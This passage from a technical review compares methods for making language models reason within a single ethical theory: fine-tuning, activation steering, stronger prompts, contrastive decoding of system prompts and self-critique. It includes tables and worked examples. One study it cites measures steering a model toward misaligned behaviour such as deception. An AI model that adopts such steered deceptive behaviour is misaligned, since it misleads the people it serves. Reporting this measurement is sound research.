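An and Du run this risk because Claude Sonnet 4, a model with thorough safety training, labelled both the training and test data. If Claude avoided a harsh utilitarian conclusion and labelled the gentler action as utilitarian, the reward would favour that action, the test would count it as correct, and the trained model's score would rise. The wounded soldier case shows that Claude didn't always do this. But it chose the same action under all three theories in 509 of the 680 dilemmas, even though people had found all of these dilemmas hard to agree on. Much of that agreement may be genuine, but some may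 come from Claude applying the same default values and justifying them in each theory's terms.

Dropping those 509 dilemmas keeps the most suspicious labels out of training. It also discards any dilemma where the theories should have disagreed but Claude labeled them as agreeing, and these may be the cases a model most needs to practice on. The labels matter more here than the traces, because the reinforcement learning stage rewarded only the chosen action and the keywords.

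An and Du sensibly had Claude reason from the theory first and then choose an action, instead of giving it an action and asking which theory would justify it. Zhang and colleagues were less strict. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, they told it the right one and asked for a rationalisation, so some of their training data consists of reasons written to fit an answer the model had been given. This may be another reason those justifications gave poor results.

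To limit leakage, Del Pinal and colleagues generated the answers with Hermes 3 405B, a version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model with only light safety training. They chose it because a model with heavier safety training might bias the answers or interact with the constitutions in unexpected ways. They also had Hermes criticise and rewrite each answer over three rounds.

Their co-worker example suggests that both steps were worth taking, and that the choice of generator was not enough by itself. After the first round, the supposedly consequentialist answer included the claim that intentionally harming others is "never the right path". A consequentialist can't accept that as a basic principle, since harming one person may sometimes prevent much greater harm. By the third round, the claim was gone and the answer was based on the damage to the colleague and the team. So the lightly trained model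 also mixed ordinary morality into its assigned theory, and repeated checks against the constitution removed it, at least in this case.

The two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing their results can't show how much the generator matters. To find out, researchers could have Claude and Hermes answer the same dilemmas under the same theory, ask philosophers to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of answers. Requests like the one about the co-worker would help little, because every theory calls for refusing them. The dilemmas would have to resemble that of the wounded soldier, where the theory requires something that a well-behaved assistant tends to avoid recommending.

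## The case for steering activations toward an ethical theory

Fine-tuning on a theory's reasoning requires someone to write out that reasoning, and the writer's own values can end up in the model. Activation steering instead relies on what the model has already learned. The model was trained on Kant, Mill and their critics, so its activations should differ when it reasons from duties and when it reasons from welfare. If researchers can find that difference, they can push the activations towards one theory while the model generates its answer, without retraining it.

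Steering would be convenient because switching the edit off restores the original model, so one copy can serve a Kantian user and a utilitarian user in turn. Researchers can also adjust the edit's strength. Steering might succeed where an instruction fails, because a model's default values can affect how it interprets an instruction, while a steering vector doesn't depend on that interpretation. The vector can also act on every token, including those in the last line, where the model may soften a strict verdict.

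### Reading a theory from the activations

Steering can only select a theory if the activations distinguish that theory from others. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activations. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict each theory's score at each step of a model's reasoning. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe used layer 63 of 81 and had 22% lower error than a baseline that used only the step number. In Qwen2.5-72B, the best probe used layer 17 of 81 and had 17% lower error than the baseline. The activations therefore contain some information about theories, but the probes recovered only a modest amount of it.

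Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models have more than a single signal for good and bad. They used the ETHICS benchmark, a large collection of short moral questions grouped under deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense. If models had only one signal, a probe trained on one group should do about equally well on all the others. Instead, accuracy varied widely. A deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue questions correctly, but a common-sense probe got only 51% of the justice questions right, which is no better than guessing.

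The six models in that study therefore seem to have several moral signals. But the probes' predictions often changed when the researchers reworded the questions, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. Steering along the probes' directions changed how often the models picked option A over option B but didn't improve their accuracy.

The signals also overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns from psychology, such as care, loyalty and authority, which are not ethical theories. The average cosine between their directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For a matched set of non-moral concepts, it was 0.013. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar overlap among six moral systems in 13 models.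 Each system has its own direction, but steering along one can substitute for steering along another. This complicates steering, because a theory can be detectable in the activations without being separately selectable.

Information in the activations may also have no effect on the answer. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a probe could read the moral framing of an event from a model that had only been pretrained, but that this information didn't affect the model's judgement. The information did affect the judgement after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and the framing signal was then 8.4 times more closely aligned with the judgement.

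Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they steered their two models at the layers where the probes worked best. Their steering vector pointed from reasoning that drifted between theories toward reasoning that stayed with one, so they were steering toward consistency, not a particular theory. Before steering, consistent reasoning was more accurate than drifting reasoning by 2.8 points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. Steering widened the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen but removed it in Llama (−0.2). The steered models also ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may explain part of the change.

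### An early attempt on one dilemma

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, tried to steer Gemma-2B, a small Google model, between Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. Tlaie recorded the model's activations for two short prompts, one stating that only duties matter in a moral decision and the other that only consequences do. Tlaie then gave the model a dilemma about someone who discovers that a parent has committed a crime. To make the model's reasoning more Kantian, the method rescaled its activations on the dilemma according to how much more they resembled those for the duties prompt than those for the consequences prompt. To make it more utilitarian, the method swapped the two prompts.

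In the printed example, the model recommended reporting the parent without steering and with either kind of steering, but its reasons changed. Two larger language models sorted the answers into eight schools of ethics, and the steered answers shifted in the intended directions. The effect was clearer when Tlaie edited early or late layers than middle ones.

The demonstration used one dilemma, with five samples for each layer. The two steering prompts also state moral beliefs without explaining how to apply them. A steered model that only repeated that duties matter could have counted as Kantian.

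### Blocking the unwanted branch

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) developed a much more elaborate method, called convergent-divergent routing, in *Where Paths Split*. They reasoned that a model first processes a dilemma in much the same way whichever theory it will use, and that its processing then differs by theory. Each layer of a language model has two stages that could correspond to this. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network, made of thousands of units that each respond to some pattern, then processes the result. The method searches for layers where the model uses the same heads for both theories but different units.

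To find the shared heads, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head with questions from ETHICS. The deontology questions asked whether an action was acceptable from a deontological perspective, and the utilitarian ones asked which of two situations was more pleasant. A head counted as shared if its probe predicted the labels well enough for both theories.

They found the units using the theories' names, "deontology" and "utilitarianism", without any moral questions. For each name, they took the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write the name's first token. They assigned a unit to a theory if its input weights lined up with that direction well enough. For Llama 2, this meant a score at least half a standard deviation above the layer's average.

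To steer the model toward deontological reasoning, for example, the researchers recompute the input to the feed-forward network at each branch point as if the shared heads had contributed nothing. They give the units that belong only to utilitarianism the activations this reduced input produces, and all other units keep their normal activations. The utilitarian units can still receive information from other heads and earlier layers, so the edit weakens the utilitarian branch but doesn't cut it off.

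The edit is less local than this description suggests. A layer counted as a branch point if it had a shared head and its two sets of units differed at all. In Llama 2, 25 of the 32 layers qualified, and the edit affected about a fifth of the units in each.

The method for choosing units is also open to doubt. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off at half a standard deviation above the average selects about 31% of units for any word. In Llama 2 it selected 30.6% for utilitarianism and 30.3% for deontology. About 9.9% of units were in both sets, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 9.3% of units. These figures provide no evidence that the units are related to ethics, so the case for the method depends on its effect on the model's answers.

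Yuan and colleagues tested this on 495 everyday conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Nie and colleagues used. The model had to say whether the narrator's behaviour was acceptable, then give a one-sentence reason starting with "From a [theory] perspective", where it could name either theory. The main score is the probability of the utilitarian name at that point, divided by the combined probability of both names. The table gives the average score as a percentage.

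| Model | No edit | Deontological branch blocked | Utilitarian branch blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9 | 61.0 | 15.5 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58.1 | 89.1 | 15.8 |

Blocking the utilitarian branch worked in all three models, but blocking the deontological branch worked in only two. It should have made Vicuna more utilitarian but instead lowered its score by 20 points. Yuan and colleagues describe Vicuna's response as milder, although the change was in the wrong direction.

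### Setting the balance between two theories

Blocking a branch is all or nothing. For finer control, Yuan and colleagues looked for two directions to steer along, one for each theory. They ran the model on about 14,000 other Reddit conflicts, once with each branch blocked, and recorded the activations at each branch point. They then applied common spatial patterns, a technique from the analysis of brain recordings, which looks for the direction $w$ that maximises

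$$\frac{w^\top S_U\, w}{w^\top S_D\, w}.$$

$S_U$ and $S_D$ describe how the activations vary across conflicts in the utilitarian and deontological runs. The direction with the highest ratio is the utilitarian direction $u$, and the one with the lowest is the deontological direction $d$. Taking the ratio removes variation that both runs share, which would otherwise hide the difference between the theories. But the ratio compares the spread of the activations, not their averages. It's also the same for $w$ and $-w$, so we can't use it to tell which of the two is more utilitarian.

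The choice of directions matters a great deal. With directions taken from activations recorded under prompts that named a theory, which is closer to how people usually build steering vectors, Llama 2 still named utilitarianism about half the time when set to pure deontology. With directions from the blocked runs, it did so about 1% of the time.

The last step, dual logit calibration, sets the size of the push. The user chooses weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ that add up to 1. The method scores the current activations $h$ along each direction, as $k\,u \cdot h$ and $k\,d \cdot h$, where $k$ is a scaling factor. It then looks for an update $\Delta h$ after which a softmax of the two scores equals the chosen weights. A softmax of two numbers depends only on the difference between them, so with $a = d - u$ the requirement becomes

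$$k\, a \cdot (h + \Delta h) = \ln\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}.$$

Many updates satisfy this. The smallest one points along $a$:

$$\Delta h = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\ln(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a \cdot h}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; a.$$

Suppose the user wants 0.8 deontology and 0.2 utilitarianism, the current projection $a \cdot h$ is 0.2, and the squared norm $\lVert a \rVert^2$ is 1.5. Let $k$ be 1, as it was for all three models. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.386, so the coefficient is (1.386 − 0.2)/1.5, or about 0.79. Adding $0.79a$ to the activations raises the projection from 0.2 to 1.386, and the softmax then gives deontology 0.8, up from 0.55.

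The method repeats this calculation for each token at every branch point. If the projection were 1.386, the method would add nothing. If it were 3, the coefficient would be −1.08 and the method would push the activation back towards utilitarianism. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength whatever the projection, and researchers have to find a suitable strength by trial and error.

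The formula guarantees only the projection at the edited layer. Later layers still process the result, so the researchers had to measure whether the model's answers matched the chosen weights. They tried settings from 0% to 100% utilitarian in steps of 10 percentage points and compared the average score at each setting with the setting itself. The average error was 2.2 percentage points for Llama 2, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. For Vicuna, the researchers first had to block a branch, because the calibrated update alone couldn't separate settings above 50% from those below it.

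They also compared their method with a prompt that stated the two weights and with two simpler kinds of steering. The table shows the average error in percentage points, over all eleven settings and over just the two pure ones (100% utilitarian and 100% deontological).

| Method | Llama 2, all | Llama 2, pure | Vicuna, all | Vicuna, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the weights | 15.1 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
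| Steering selected attention heads | 10.7 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Steering the best single layer | 9.7 | 15.4 | 16.3 | 1.1 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 0.1 |

The new method is clearly the best at mixing theories. But someone who wants a Kantian answer needs only one theory, and in that setting the prompt alone led both models to name the right theory almost every time, so steering had almost no room to improve on this measure.

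In the mixtures, a setting of 70% utilitarian means that about 70% of answers name utilitarianism, not that each answer gives welfare 70% of the weight. Each answer names a single theory, and the researchers discarded answers that analysed both. The mixtures could be useful for simulating a population with mixed moral views, an application Yuan and colleagues mention, but they have little to do with fidelity to one theory.

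Steering had moderate side effects. Scores on school maths, trivia and translation between French and English held up at most settings, but fell noticeably in Vicuna and Yi as the setting approached pure deontology, which a Kantian user would choose. These tests don't cover safety behaviour, which steering can also affect. The steered models took 15% to 52% longer per token. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the steered answers at 4.9 out of 5 for Llama 2, 4.6 for Vicuna and 4.1 for Yi.

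### Naming a theory and applying it

All these scores measure which theory's name the model writes after "From a". A model could write "From a deontological perspective" and then justify a lie by the harm it avoids, which is the kind of leakage steering should prevent, and the answer would still count as fully deontological.

The method makes this problem worse because it selects a theory's units by how well they line up with the first token of the theory's name, and the score counts the same token. Blocking those units could therefore change which name the model writes without changing how it reasons. Yuan and colleagues had a sensible reason for using this score, since it is continuous and doesn't rely on another model to grade how deontological an answer is, but it can't show that the model applied the theory.

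Their best reply is a human evaluation. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, to judge 100 answers from Llama 2 and 100 from Vicuna. The participants decided whether the justification in each answer matched the theory that the answer named, and said yes for 81% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's.

So most of the answers contained more than the right label. It is unclear how much of this is due to steering, because the model writes the theory's name first, and a language model that has just written "From a deontological perspective" tends to continue with something about duties even without steering. If steering changed only the name, the rest of the sentence would probably still match it most of the time. Researchers could test this by writing the theory's name for the unsteered model, letting it finish the sentence, and checking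 whether participants accept fewer of the justifications. Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison.

The evaluation was also lenient. Participants saw the theory's name before they judged the reason, which makes a vague remark about respect or fairness easy to accept. Hiding the name and asking which theory the reason came from would have been a stricter test. People can also recognise a sentence about duty as deontological without checking whether it applies Kant's test correctly, and a single sentence gives a model few chances to depart from the theory. Even so, participants rejected 15% to 19% of the answers, which is the closest the study comes to a count of leakage.

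In a smaller test that named neither theory, Yuan and colleagues asked the steered Llama 2 which principle should take priority in general. Option A was never to violate rights or duties, and option B was to maximise overall welfare even if that meant violating a right. At settings of 80%, 50% and 20% utilitarian, it chose B in 88%, 47% and 13% of its answers. This is evidence that steering affects more than the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism".

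This is still far from applying a theory. The model answered the same abstract question 495 times and never had to reason about a case. As with An and Du's model, the result could also reflect a preference for the letter B, which always marked the utilitarian option here. Xu and colleagues changed this kind of letter preference by steering.

Longer answers without a fixed opening, scored for both theories, would give more direct evidence. So would the competing-target test from *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, which compares a vector with one built the same way for a rival theory. Researchers should also steer models already instructed to use the theory. In the main experiment, the prompt let the model choose instead of assigning it a theory, so the results can't show whether steering removes leakage that remains after a clear instruction.

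### Separating the framing from the verdict

A steering vector built from rule-based answers might only make a model stricter, not more deontological, because rules often forbid things. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, designed a dataset to separate these two effects. Some questions state a rule and ask whether an action is acceptable given that rule. Others ask whether it is acceptable considering the outcomes for those involved. For each framing, the correct answer is "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the other half. The training set has 180 questions for each of the four combinations of framing and answer.

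Shi trained one probe to detect the framing and another to detect the correct verdict, then used their weights as directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations' position along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Their position along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B showed the same separation. So rule questions and outcome questions don't differ only in strictness.

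Steering Qwen along the framing direction changed its answers more than twice as much as steering along random directions did. It also raised accuracy on the 240 test questions from 61.3% to 65.0%, a net gain of nine correct answers. Eight of the nine came from outcome questions where the right answer was "acceptable". Qwen had been far too strict on these questions, and steering raised its accuracy on them from 18% to 32%.

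That pattern suggests a simpler explanation, that steering made the model more lenient. Shi reports that steering made "acceptable" more likely for all four kinds of question. But even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because her results conflict. For rule questions where the right answer is "acceptable", one table gives a shift of 2.03 towards "acceptable" and another gives a shift of 1.08 away from it, both for Qwen at the same layer and strength.

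Shi also wrote ten conflict pairs, in which two framings of the same situation have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare drug, and both a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list need it. Both questions ask whether it is acceptable to give the drug to the 70-year-old. The correct answer is yes to the rule question, where the doctor must follow the order of the list, and no to the outcome question, where treating the child would save about 60 more years of life.

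Steering raised the number of correct answers to the ten rule questions from four to seven. It changed none of the answers to the outcome questions, eight of which were already correct. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups. But she also points out that the model may have been too confident about the outcome questions for any push to change its answers. In that case, a general push would have given the same result, and the only evidence for a framing-specific effect is three changed answers.

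The hardest test used 32 questions that Shi wrote in new words, including the conflict pairs. The framing probe had been right every time on test questions that followed the original templates, but it identified the framing in only 59.4% of the new ones (19 of 32). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A simple list of keywords that signal a rule or an outcome scored 75.0% (24 of 32). The probe beat two classifiers trained on word frequencies in the original questions, which scored 50.0% and 43.8%, so it may have learned something beyond the templates. But it could have achieved its score by detecting only the wording of the questions.

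Two other results support the same conclusion. When the prompt suggested neither framing, the activations' position along the framing direction barely correlated with the kind of reasoning the model chose (−0.06). Removing the direction from the activations had almost no selective effect on the model's judgements, so the model doesn't depend on it.

This is why Shi calls the two conditions rule-based and consequence-based rather than "deontological" and "utilitarian". A moral theory has commitments that her questions don't test, such as Kant's universal-law test or the utilitarian's sum of welfare. Her experiment changes only how someone asks a question. In the doctor's case, a Kantian wouldn't have to accept the waiting list as binding just because the prompt states it as a rule. A utilitarian would want to know what happens to public trust if doctors ignore such lists, as well as how many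 years each patient has left.

The same caution applies to the ETHICS labels that Yuan and colleagues used to find their attention heads. In one of the benchmark's deontology items, someone who was supposed to bathe the dog gives the excuse that it is going to the groomer today. A head can help predict whether people accept that excuse without encoding anything like Kant's test. The utilitarian questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant, but an act utilitarian has to compare actions by their effects on everyone. Naming directions that depend on these heads after the theories is also unjustified until someone grades the steered answers against each theory's own standard.

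## The case for stronger instructions with the model left unchanged

People turn to fine-tuning and steering when an instruction hasn't worked. But the instruction is often a single line, such as "answer as a Kantian", and the simplest response is to write a better one. The argument is that a well-specified instruction already selects a theory more reliably than an edit to the model's activations. Two experiments on ethical theories offer some support. When Huang and colleagues told six OpenAI models which theory to use, that theory was dominant in about 96% of responses. When a prompt in Yuan and colleagues' tests asked for only one theory, the model named it almost every time.

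An instruction also has no lasting effect on the model's own values, because it doesn't change the weights. The same is true of a steering vector once it is switched off. But an instruction can explain that a user wants a Kantian analysis, which lets the model apply the theory without adopting it, while a vector added at every token can't convey that context.

### Four ways to strengthen an instruction

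A prompt that only names a theory relies on whatever the model associates with the name, which for Kant may be little more than strictness about rules. Defining the theory, as the *MoReBench* prompts do, relies less on those associations. In the murderer-at-the-door case, a definition could state that the maxim must pass the universal-law test, that expected harm can't decide the verdict, and that the final recommendation must follow from the test. The last requirement is meant to keep the model from softening its last line, which the theory's name alone doesn't prevent.

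Worked examples, including one where the Kantian keeps an unwelcome verdict, show the model how to follow the definition. However, the model may copy an incidental feature of the examples, such as always ending with a prohibition.

An instruction can also specify how strongly the model should favour something, for instance "strongly" or "slightly". This suits a value like security, which people hold to different degrees, but not a moral theory. A maxim either passes Kant's test or fails it, so asking the model to be strongly Kantian adds nothing to a good definition and may produce a caricature. Nobody appears to have compared all four kinds of instruction on an ethical theory, and the evidence on examples and intensity comes from targets other than ethical theories.

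### Prompting compared with steering and training

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from a catalogue of features that automatic tools had found inside these models. Each method had to make the model include a concept in its replies to ordinary requests. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to put before the request. Fine-tuning used 72 replies that contained the concept, and most of the steering methods used those and 72 that didn't.

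A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}.$$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that scores 0 on anything gets 0. A method therefore can't win by forcing the concept into nonsense. These are the averages over the two layers tested in each model:

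| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied for first place in the small model and clearly won in the larger one, where it scored 50% higher than in the small one. The difference between average activations, the usual recipe for a steering vector, steered both models poorly, even though the same vectors were among the best tools for detecting whether a text contained a concept. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the bottom row, arguing that sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labelled examples, can outperform simple baselines.

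The fine-tuning result may be due to the small training sets. Zhang and colleagues, who trained on many labelled examples, found that training worked much better than a prompt alone. *AxBench* also scores a model on whether it includes a concept, which is closer to using Kantian vocabulary than to reasoning as a Kantian. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of concepts leans towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas.

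*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests abstract and concrete targets separately. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific one to use the word "self-authored". The researchers tested eight targets at each level in several domains, on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored replies from 0 to 4, again with a harmonic mean. The table gives averages over the three models for personality and for reasoning patterns, such as drawing only conclusions that follow from the stated premises.

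| Method | Personality: broad | Narrower | Specific | Reasoning: broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no examples | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.42 | 3.19 |
| Prompt, three examples | 3.17 | 3.43 | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.52 | 3.54 |
| Difference between averages | 2.82 | 3.05 | 0.07 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 0.14 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 2.90 | 3.31 | 1.23 | 2.24 | 1.76 | 0.60 |

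Steering did slightly better than a prompt without examples on broad personality traits, but far worse on reasoning patterns, even at the broadest level. Applying Kant's test means following a procedure, so the reasoning results, which strongly favour prompting, are probably the better guide to how well the two methods would work for ethical theories.

The examples helped in every column. Each paired an answer that met the target with one that didn't. The same format could pair a faithful Kantian answer with one that weighs harms but uses Kantian language. In tests with up to 16 examples, the first few brought most of the benefit for broad targets, and adding more sometimes lowered the scores for specific targets.

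Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar divide across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They list fine-tuning among their methods, but they mainly compare steering with a one-line prompt that assigns a role. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. Steering scored slightly higher on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the prompt) and on misaligned behaviour such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on social roles such as a pirate or a vegan advocate (67.1 against 88.7) and on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1).

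Their explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. A Kantian needs both the disposition and the knowledge of how to test a maxim, and a leaking answer lacks that knowledge. Steering also reduced the average relevance of answers to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20, so a well-chosen strength may lower both scores less.

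None of these three studies tests an ethical theory. Their judges assess whether a reply expresses a concept or trait, so an answer that uses the language of duty to excuse the lie to the murderer could score well. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* does use ethical theories, and it includes prompting as a positive control, a method expected to work.

### Which values an instruction can move

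How well an instruction works depends on the model and the value. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested ten models on 32 values drawn from Schwartz's theory, moral foundations theory, lists of human rights, and the basic duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and helping others. The prompt told the model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects the value being tested. A judge model then ranked each answer among five reference texts whose support for the value was already known. The researchers combined three such rankings into a score from −10 to 10, then subtracted the score of the model's default answer to measure the instruction's effect.

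Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when prompted to reject a value. On benevolence and universalism, they stayed close to their defaults even when the prompt included "strongly rejects". Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 moved moderately, while Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4's small movement adds to the doubts about An and Du's training data, which that model wrote.

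Some values, including conformity, barely moved in any direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt supported them but hardly fell when it opposed them. Security moved mostly downward because the models already endorsed it strongly. If a value starts at 8 on a scale that ends at 10, no instruction can raise it by more than 2 points.

This ceiling probably affects ethical theories too. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, asked six models whether they would say various statements, including ones for and against three ethical theories. With no instruction, the estimated probability of an answer in favour of virtue ethics was between 0.83 and 0.97, compared with 0.74 to 0.94 for utilitarianism and 0.61 to 0.82 for deontology. An instruction to reason as a virtue ethicist therefore has little room to raise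 agreement, and a small rise doesn't show whether it worked, since a model that ignored the instruction would score almost as well.

Kim and colleagues also gave each model instructions on five values at once, ranging from strong support to strong rejection. The strongly supported value dominated the answer, and the instructions to reject other values mostly weakened those values without reversing them. A prompt that tells a model to follow duty and disregard welfare may likewise work mainly through the instruction to follow duty. Weakening the role of welfare could be enough, because a Kantian answer may still mention it.

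The researchers also used the same prompts to convey intensity through examples, replacing the words "strongly values" with three sample texts of matching strength. The examples had a gentler effect than the words. The largest shifts became smaller, although some of the values that had been hard to shift moved a little more. Working through activations and embeddings gave the researchers only limited control over values.

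### Subtracting the default answer

If a model's default values still influence its answers despite a good instruction, a developer can strengthen the instruction's effect numerically. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with contrastive decoding of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. At each step, the method runs the same model twice on the same conversation, once with the target system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant."

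Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The method chooses the next token from

$$p_\alpha = \text{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big),$$

where $z^{\text{sys}}$ holds the scores under the target prompt, $z^{\text{def}}$ holds those under the default, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is ordinary prompting. In terms of probabilities, the formula is equivalent to

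$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p_{\text{sys}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{sys}}(x)}{p_{\text{def}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

A token gains if it is more likely under the target prompt than under the default, and loses if it is less likely.

Suppose a model has examined the murderer case as a Kantian and is finishing the sentence "Lying to him would be". Here is the calculation for $\alpha = 1$, with invented scores for three possible tokens.

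| Next token | Default score | Kantian score | Difference | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 35% | 81% |
| understandable | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 52% | 15% |
| permissible | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 13% | 4% |

The Kantian prompt had made "wrong" more likely relative to "understandable", but "understandable" was still the most likely word. Amplifying the difference the prompt made puts "wrong" first.

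Dong and colleagues tested the method on five open models. The clearest evidence that it can overcome a default comes from prompts asking a model to act as a student who is bad at maths. Qwen2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems when an ordinary prompt gave this instruction. The table shows this and several other results, in percent.

| Test | Model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
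| Maths solved as a weak student (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| Maths solved as a strong student | Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
| Formatting instructions followed | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Off-topic questions refused, when told to refuse them | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
| On-topic questions accepted | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |

High strengths also cause damage. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance of on-topic questions as stable, but Llama went from accepting nearly all of them to rejecting more than half. They also report an average gain of 5.2 points on formatting instructions at $\alpha = 1$, but the five gains in their results average 3.1. Their advice to start with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 seems sensible.

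The test closest to ethical theories uses questions from Miehling and colleagues. The score is roughly how much more a model agrees with a view when the prompt supports it than when the prompt opposes it, as a share of the whole scale. On the ethics and philosophy questions, with one supporting or opposing statement in the prompt, an $\alpha$ of 2 raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.80 to 0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B. With five statements, Llama's score reached 1.03, above the supposed maximum of 1, so small differences deserve little weight.

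These are yes-or-no questions, and the model never has to reason about a dilemma. The use of contrastive decoding against moral leakage is therefore an inference from its success against other defaults, and that success may not carry over fully. The method amplifies every difference between the two runs, and the runs may differ more in their use of words such as "maxim" and "duty" than in their verdicts. It could then increase Kantian vocabulary more than Kantian reasoning. And if a welfare argument is equally likely under both prompts, there is no difference to amplify, so the method does nothing to discourage the argument.

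It might help to replace the default second prompt with one that describes the leak itself, for example an assistant that uses Kantian terms but decides by comparing harms. Both runs would then use Kantian vocabulary, so most of it would cancel out and the difference would lie mainly in the reasons. Dong and colleagues tried this kind of contrast on the off-topic questions, with a second prompt describing an overly helpful assistant. At $\alpha = 2$, Llama refused 55.3% of the off-topic questions and still accepted 97.1% of the on-topic ones. But it refused only 3.5% of off-topic questions written to trick it, compared with 30.4% when the second prompt was the default.

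The second run roughly doubles the computation for each answer. The developer also needs the model's scores for all possible next tokens, which open models provide but many commercial services don't.

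## The case for a self-critique pass, and what it can correct

Even with a good instruction, a model writes its answer one token at a time and can't go back to change an early sentence that conflicts with a later one. In a self-critique pass, it judges a finished draft against a written standard. The argument for the pass is that this is easier than writing a faithful answer. A model that lets a welfare argument into a Kantian answer may still recognise the argument when told to look for it.

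### A pass for a Kantian answer

The critique prompt can set out four steps. The model lists the reasons the draft gives for its verdict, checks whether Kant's theory allows each one, and removes or replaces any it doesn't allow. It then checks whether the verdict still follows from the revised reasons.

Suppose a woman is dying after a car crash and asks her doctor whether her son survived. He didn't. The user wants a Kantian answer on whether the doctor may say that he did, and the model drafts this:

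> You have a duty to respect your patient, and respect includes compassion. The truth would only add to her pain in her last hours, and she would surely want to be spared it. Doctors should normally be honest, but here a kind lie is permissible.

| Reason in the draft | Does the theory admit it? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Respect includes compassion | Partly: Kant recognises a duty to help others, but it doesn't license a lie | Keep the respect and say what it requires |
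| The truth would add to her pain | Not as a ground for permitting the lie | Remove |
| She would want to be spared | Her wishes matter, but the draft only guesses at them, and her question suggests the opposite | Ask her how much she wants to know |

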